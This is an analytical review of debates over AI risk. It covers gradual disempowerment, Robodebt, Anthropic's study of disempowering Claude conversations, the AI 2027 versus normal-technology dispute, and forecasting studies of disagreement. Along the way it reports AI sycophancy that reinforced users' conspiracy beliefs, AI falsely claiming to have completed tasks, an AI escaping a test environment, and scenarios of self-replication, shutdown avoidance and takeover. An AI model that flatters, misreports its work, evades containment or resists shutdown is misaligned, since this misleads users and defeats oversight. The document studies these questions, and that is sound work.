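Repair is fastest when D is 50, at 5 points a year. If a is 4, the damage levels off at about 28. If a is 6, repair never catches up, and the damage reaches 100 after about fifty years, although it never grows by more than 6 points a year. The country with more harm might only be using the same systems in more places, without having more capable AI. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure D, but the example shows why a list of moderate harms is not enough to predict a collapse. In these terms, Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback is that Kasirzadeh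 leaves out the repair term.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) want research on existential risk to move in roughly this direction. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found few that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. They searched the literature in September 2024, a few months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so their review is little evidence of how far the field has moved since.

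### Small harms in conversations

Kasirzadeh's list of harms includes manipulation by AI assistants, and researchers have now measured something close to it. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three dangers: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over personal decisions.

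Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. The rate of moderate or severe potential was around 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%.

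The usual cause was flattery, in which Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, often because they sought agreement. Claude invented something false less often. In one group of conversations, it agreed with users that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against them. This takes little capability, but there is an incentive for it, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, and companies use such ratings in training. The share of these conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of person who sends feedback had changed.

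The model's ratings are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The model rated each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person over months, and users who came to regret something may never have returned to say so. The figures probably understate how common harm is.

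The definition of disempowerment matters more for the dispute over structural risk. *Who's in Charge?* counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. By this standard, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered, and so is a Robodebt recipient who knows exactly why the bill is wrong but cannot get anyone to cancel it. The study measures whether people lose their own judgement, but provides almost no evidence on whether employers and governments still take it into account.

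### What permanent loss would require

Robodebt ended because people and institutions that the software did not control could still act against it. Recipients could sue, independent lawyers could read the statute, and the government had to obey the Federal Court. The welfare department could also go back to asking for payslips. Even so, stopping the income averaging took more than four years from the first pilots.

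Withdrawing one harmful system does not prevent another from being adopted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments publish the rules, and that a body audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. An April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily complained that a program now calculates older Australians' care packages, and that the human assessors who enter the information cannot override the result. If that account is right, people lost authority over these decisions even after the well-documented Robodebt scandal.

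Even a long series of bad systems leaves victims with evidence and a reason to fight. The loss of influence would become permanent only if courts, elections and the press also failed, and in so many places that no outside government or public could help restore them. Weak AI might contribute to that failure, but people would have to cause much of it themselves, through actions like those of the officials who misled the Ombudsman.

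A reliable system could become permanent with less opposition. If it calculated nearly every payment correctly and cheaply, few people would want the old process back, and the department would have little reason to keep staff who knew how to run it. Claimants might have no say in the rules and nobody to argue with, but as long as their payments were correct, they would have no wrongful debt to challenge in court.

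## How fast AI is adopted, and whether people resist

Before a welfare department can depend on a reliable AI system, a company has to turn a model into a product, the department has to buy it, and managers have to reorganise work around it. Each step takes time, and somebody can refuse at any of them. People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about how long these steps take and whether refusing is realistic when competitors go ahead.

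### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes inventing AI methods, such as large language models, from building products with them, and both from adoption and diffusion. Narayanan applied a four-stage version to programming in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Models became better at writing code, and companies turned them into coding agents. Programmers then adopted these, casually at first and later with more discipline. In the fourth stage, adaptation, firms and professions reorganise to suit the technology. Narayanan claims that this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

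His precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric generator and left the rest alone gained little. They took about forty years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, so they could lay out the whole building along a production line. They then had to change how they trained and hired workers.

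The risk of harm also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor list about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending, and find that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on doctors already suspecting the condition.

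Developers of products for dangerous settings also have to learn slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers had to gather experience on real roads and could expand testing only a little each round.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop rising AI capability from turning into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An organisation can restrict a system to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers like those introduced in stock markets after the 2010 Flash Crash. They expect a growing share of human work to be specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. In their view, people keep control by choosing what to delegate. But the people who choose are often not the people affected; Robodebt's recipients, for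 example, never agreed to let software judge their claims.

The word "normal" causes some confusion, though the label matters less than how fast AI is adopted. When Narayanan repeated the comparison with electricity in his interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that something on that scale still feels pretty abnormal.

### The reply from AI Futures

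The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at every cognitive task. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and staff training to adopt a sepsis tool, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

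Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also objected to treating access to AI as evidence of its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now as well as how fast it will spread.

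AI Futures also argues that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. This argument would hold even if hospitals took fifty years to adopt AI. Laboratories face little regulation and already know how to use their own models. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that more capable AI does research faster, which produces more capable AI. In the scenario, AI raises the pace of software progress in the field to 1.5 times the human rate by early 2026, and the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. AI Futures expects a superintelligent system to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

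It also denies that learning has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed decades because current AI learns poorly from limited data. That is a good reply to the claim about learning, but a teenager who has learned to drive still needs someone else to issue a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar main reason for doubting that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. The obstacles lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. AI Futures could answer that a sufficiently persuasive system would persuade officials to approve it. The two sides would then disagree about how officials and voters would behave, as well as about the technology.

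Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves the recursive self-improvement Lifland describes.

### The joint article of November 2025

In July 2025, members of the two groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, which both sets of authors revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

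Much of the disagreement depends on what "strong AGI" means. The article defines it as AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Before that point, when AI takes over one task, people will probably be able to move to another, and some other bottleneck will limit the pace of the whole process. Industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems.

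Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. This concession barely weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since it nearly follows from the definition of strong AGI. A system that adapts better than the best people would also be better at whatever new work people moved to. They think nobody can build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world.

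All the authors thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But none would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website and sometimes claimed to have booked one when it hadn't. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most of the work and AI unable to discover new science independently. But they expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet has.

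The *AI 2027* team agreed only narrowly that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. All three had given somewhat earlier estimates when they published the scenario.

Both sides hold that nobody has solved alignment. They want everyone to treat each system as possibly misaligned and to give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They also want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the models, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have their own experts who can follow the industry. Both sides generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, partly because defenders can learn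 to use it against attacks, but they warn that a rapid rise in capability would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

That is a long list for groups that the public treats as opposites. It's mostly a list of what people should do, though. Agreeing that AI should not run a government does not commit anyone to predicting that governments will hold back. The authors remain divided over what happens later:

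| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How might strong AGI come about? | Laboratories automate AI research, and progress then accelerates sharply | Only through feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What would very high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close automated AI research is | Little about whether AI can replace people in a job |
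| How long will AI fail at simple everyday tasks? | Plausibly less than five years, probably less than ten | Probably much longer |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes for weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones | Yes, and it may not be especially hard |

At least one forecast has changed since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. By Patel's account, Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. He expects superintelligence in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the quiet 2029 he had endorsed a year earlier. Erdil put the same chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that either probability is high enough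 for society to need a plan.

Narayanan has kept his timetable but now says more about self-improvement. He told his July 2026 audience that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In September Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research led by its model Claude, under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's models helped to make the ratings behind these figures. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, leaving them the work between tasks that is hard to specify. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He says a fully closed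 loop of self-improvement could break that balance, and would be a better target for regulation than the computing power a model uses.

Narayanan has come closer to AI Futures on this point. Both now treat the moment when people leave the research loop as decisive. He thinks society can decide not to let that happen.

### What the adoption figures measure

Narayanan and Kapoor first cite how little time people spend using AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and added an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points to labour productivity. The productivity gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate treats an hour of work with AI as worth about an hour and a quarter without it. AI Futures replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Several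 media outlets reported that AI may have produced the Trump administration's tariff rates, which the government denies. If AI did produce them, one short session could have affected trade with most of the world.

The share of US firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). The share would reach 80% in a little under ten years if it kept gaining four points every eight months, or in a little over four years if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two data points are too few to tell which path adoption is following. The share also doesn't measure how much work each firm delegates to AI, since a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed over its accounts.

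McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring delegation. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and "any effect" could mean almost nothing. The gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of firms that have adopted a new technology without reorganizing their work around it. It also suggests that managers extend AI before it raises profits, perhaps because they expect it to or fear being left behind, so delegation could spread quickly even if returns are slow.

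Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of their work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Most of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing it, perhaps during review, testing or deciding what to build. Better AI could take over some of that work. Downloads are harder to raise, because they depend on how many programs people want. They also measure benefit imperfectly, since they exclude programs that firms write for their own use.

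None of these figures covers research inside the AI companies, where AI Futures expects the decisive change. Anthropic's chart does, but leading a task is not the same as speeding up progress. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, a sceptical essay published the same month, Naam (2026) read the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

A more fundamental reason the adoption figures cannot settle the long-run question is that both sides said in the joint article that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI arrived. Both therefore expected a slow year for agents. Rapid adoption would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, but a slow start is only weak evidence against AI Futures, whose scenario accelerates only when research can proceed without waiting for people.

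### Refusal and conflict

Slow diffusion would give people time to object. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm leave little room for such objections. In these scenarios, feedback makes matters worse, and harm hardly ever provokes opposition that reduces it. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic because they treat society as mostly passive while technology advances.

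Jedlička has plenty of counterexamples from history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt training data. He thinks opponents of AI may be better placed than the machine breakers were, because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who can organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

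This opposition can begin before the technology arrives. People who believe that AI caused a round of layoffs can mobilise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people who expect very powerful AI react strongly enough to redirect its development. Predicting superintelligence could then help to prevent it. Similarly, an executive's claim that a product will replace half the workforce may attract investors but also lead people to vote to ban it.

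Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, which Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and social security than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. He expects the three to adopt AI at different speeds and with different results.

Jedlička's critique shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but it gives less reason to think the decline would stop. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as he acknowledges, and the looms stayed in use. A failed uprising can also strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and suppose that AI-equipped security forces could contain it. Jedlička accepts that their scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He offers a wider range of possible futures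 but does not say how likely each one is.

### Whether competition defeats refusal

The main reply to Jedlička is that competition may prevent people from holding back even if they want to. According to Kulveit and colleagues, firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Lifland described the same pressure between states: if one country doesn't put AI in charge of an industrial build-up, another will "and wreck that country". *AI 2027* does include resistance, with an employee leaking safety warnings to the New York Times and a committee voting on whether to slow down. But Lifland said he and his co-authors struggled to write a realistic ending in which the slowdown lasted more than two or three months, because the geopolitical assumptions it required were so hard to make.

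This argument holds only if delegation brings an advantage large enough to take customers or territory from those who refuse, and if no authority can bind all the competitors. McKinsey's flat profit figure suggests that the advantage is still small for most companies, though it could grow as systems improve. Whether such an authority exists varies a good deal from case to case.

Within one country, governments have often used regulation to stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of fire safety in American garment factories, food safety in meatpacking, and the steamboat industry. Companies in these industries neglected safety because the consequences fell on others. Once regulation made the companies bear those consequences, careful firms no longer had to lose to careless ones. A careless company can even fall behind its careful rival when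 regulators refuse to let it operate. The robotaxi company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. Regulators revoked its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of the reason it fell behind.

No regulator can restrain a country by revoking its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their historical cases do not answer Lifland's argument about states. Jedlička's point about divergent regions could support either side. A cautious Europe might show that people can live well while delegating less to AI, or other regions might overtake it. Much depends on whether a country that holds back becomes somewhat poorer than its rivals, which voters might accept, or loses the ability to defend itself.

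This is a causal disagreement. Two people could accept the same forecast of what AI will do in 2035 and how much money it will save, and still disagree about whether those savings would weaken or strengthen opposition. The most informative cases would be professions or countries that restricted AI after it had clearly become profitable elsewhere. If they kept their restrictions for years without losing their markets, the argument from competition would look weaker. If their firms moved abroad, or their legislatures relaxed the restrictions as soon as rivals pulled ahead, Jedlička's mechanisms would seem only to delay adoption.

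The speed of adoption also affects whether people can resist. An office that automates over ten years gives its staff time to see who is losing out and to find allies. If AI Futures is right that the decisive adoption will happen inside a few laboratories, most people who might object will not see it unless companies have to disclose it.

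## What studies of disagreement about AI risk have found

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams found their common ground at a two-day workshop. Two years earlier, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 participants who disagreed more widely about the danger from AI to debate it for eight weeks. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in 2025.

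The Institute was trying to explain the results of a tournament it held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. Some readers thought the superforecasters had never taken in the arguments for concern, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

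### Eight weeks of argument

The study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, had 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them.

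All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may have contributed little to that fall. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

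The participants seemed to understand one another. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise that person's position. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They allow that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach, and some participants still complained that the other group had misread them.

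### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would be resolved by 2030, and the Institute collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe given a "no", because a participant's current estimate of catastrophe must equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

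A question about an alarming event can be useless as a crux if the answer wouldn't change a person's estimate of the risk. In a worked example published with the study's data, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a participant called Eve, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate would stay at 3% if it happened, so the question scores zero for her. A better crux would have a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower somebody's estimate from 25% to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. By the Institute's measure, even this question would be only about 5% to 10% as informative as finding out for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

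That score concerns one person. A second score measures whether the answer would bring two people closer together. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned participant | 60% | 25% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap between them | | 24 points | 27 points | 17 points |

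A "yes" would widen the gap between these two to 27 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 17. If the true chance of a "yes" is 40%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17, or 21 points. The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. If they agreed, each would expect the answer to leave their own estimate of the risk unchanged on average, so the gap would also stay the same on average. Two people who expect the same things to happen by 2030 therefore can't count on those events to settle their disagreement.

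The best shared crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly a twentieth.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons for such a small effect. There are seventy years between 2030 and 2100, and the researchers may have missed better questions. Sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to move, since someone who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. And people may interpret the same answer differently. A participant who expects dangerous AI will take "an AI resisted shutdown" to mean something frightening, while one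 who doesn't will suspect a technicality. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several surprising answers arrived together, so the cruxes might have a larger effect combined than any of them had alone.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments until real-world evidence supported them. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is closer to a demonstration of harmful power-seeking than anything available in 2023, although escaping from a test environment isn't the same as self-replicating and resisting shutdown. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities feature heavily in public debate but were weak cruxes for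 both groups.

### Agreement about 2100, and a gap of four centuries

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Participants also said when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

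People who agree that machines will surpass humans at nearly all mental work this century can still differ by 405 years on when machines will be in charge. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of bottlenecks is similar.

However, the two percentages overstate the agreement about capability. A participant who expects powerful AI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2095 can both answer 90%. AI that beats people in 95% of domains may also be far weaker than what the concerned group feared. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main points of disagreement: how long it will take for AI to be far beyond humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everybody would remain difficult, and how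 well society would respond.

The question about displacement is the closest either group came to discussing gradual disempowerment, but it's ambiguous on a point that matters for that argument. A reader commenting on the Institute's summary asked whether the question covers a future in which people defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. Davidson would probably say that those people are still in control. Two participants who imagined that same future could have given dates centuries apart because they disagreed about whether it counted as displacement.

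Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics saw a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of a set of terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The gap was larger for the period before 2100, even for a catastrophe with survivors. The median chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned.

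The sceptics' forecasts started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as humans did with the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A disagreement about what counts as good evidence is a framing disagreement, so framing may explain some of the gap in forecasts.

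People whose forecasts differ may still support the same policy. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25% chance, and another called 1% a high risk.

### Arguments from a podcast

Unlike experiments that ask forecasters for probabilities, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what people say when nobody has asked them for a number. It draws on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, which feature hours-long conversations with AI researchers, technology executives and many other guests.

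They break an argument into five types of premise. A factual premise states what is or was true, such as that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. A forecast states what will be true, such as that AI systems will come to modify themselves. A causal premise states what leads to what, such as that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does. A definitional premise states what something is or amounts to. An evaluative premise states what is desirable, such as that contact with real people is better than contact with a machine.

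Two language models separately extracted each guest's arguments, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, which the models classed as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Within each topic, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models then looked in each pair for claims that could not both be true or values that clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was settled.

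One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep AI's dangers manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The analysis traces their disagreement to three questions. The first, a matter of forecasting, is whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second, a causal question, is whether a large population of good AI systems could make failures recoverable. The third, a question of fact, is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no second chance.

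The table below gives each type's share of the root disagreements in three debates. The figures in parentheses are each type's share of the premises, which is the share of root disagreements we would expect if people disagreed about every premise equally often.

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
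| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

(The 33.4% counts all disagreements, including those that follow from others. Definitions account for no more than about 4% of the roots in the first two debates.)

Guests stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them. On existential risk, two thirds of the root disagreements were about causation or forecasts. On employment, nearly half were about forecasts, because much of the debate depended on whether new jobs will replace old ones as they have before. Optimists most often argued that automating routine tasks moves people into better work. Some pessimists replied that AI can automate thinking too, so the old pattern won't repeat. Others replied that the gains will go to a few.

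The averages can hide disagreements about values. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will correct itself. They also disagree about whether a transition that is good on average still requires urgent action to help the people it hurts, which is a question of values that researchers can't settle with wage data.

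The debate about human relationships is mostly about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, argues that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objects that real human contact is preferable, and so doubts that comfort from a machine is what people were looking for. He doesn't contest the reductions Kuyda reports, so a larger trial of chatbots would not resolve their disagreement. Speakers in this debate also often address different points. Only about 26% of the opposed pairs contradicted each other directly, compared with 82% on existential risk.

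Even here, the largest group of disagreements is causal, about whether AI companions relieve isolation or crowd out friends and partners. Values and definitions are more prominent than their share of the premises would predict, but the sample has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither excess is statistically significant. The true excess for values could be as high as 21 points or could be below zero.

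An analysis of what people say on podcasts could miss values they don't state. Koçak and colleagues reply that their language models also fill in premises that an argument needs but the speaker left out, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises came from this step. This helps, but it means that a language model supplied much of the evidence about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. For the later steps, where the models classify disagreements between two people, the reliability figures measure only how often the models agreed with one another.

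Their second reply is that the adversarial collaboration also found disputes about causes and forecasts, with little moral conflict, even though participants had months in which unstated values could have emerged. This supports their position less than it seems to, because the Institute asked participants for a probability and then had them search for cruxes among questions about future events. A study designed this way will find disagreement about forecasts whether or not participants also differ in their values. The collaboration did uncover a dispute about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, but a standard of evidence does not clearly fit any of the five types of premise.

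### Who forecast AI progress better

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports how 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament were resolved. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the median expert had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Experts had given the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

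Superforecasters, who earned that name by making accurate forecasts about other subjects, expected too little of AI. This counts against the view that all high expectations of AI come from people with something to sell.

This evidence is much less helpful for deciding who is right about catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw. Because progress in capabilities was mostly a weak crux in the 2023 study, a sceptic who was badly wrong about the Olympiad could consistently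 keep the same forecast for 2100.

The next batch of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. Others concern American spending on computer research and the share of people in the labour force in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Labour figures are more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing workers than a mathematics medal is, though many other things affect them.

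The Forecasting Research Institute also hopes to learn from the 2030 answers whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead see long-term risk differently from everyone else. It has announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should show how their expectations change as results come in.

### How little the two literatures meet

Unlike the forecasters and podcast guests, who addressed the same topics, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often don't refer to one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that 75% of ethics papers never mention the safety field and 60% of safety papers never mention ethics. When papers do engage closely with the other field, ethics papers are more likely to attack it. About 1.5% of ethics papers reject the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Raji and colleagues, for example, argue that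 fears of losing control are based on systems that work better than many deployed ones do.

The two fields engage with each other most often over whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning is a topic in around 30% of the papers that try to join the two fields' problems and about 31% of those that attack the other field, but only 10% of those that ignore the other field. A safety researcher may see training a model on human preferences as a way to serve many people's values, while a critic doubts that anyone can combine contested values into one target.

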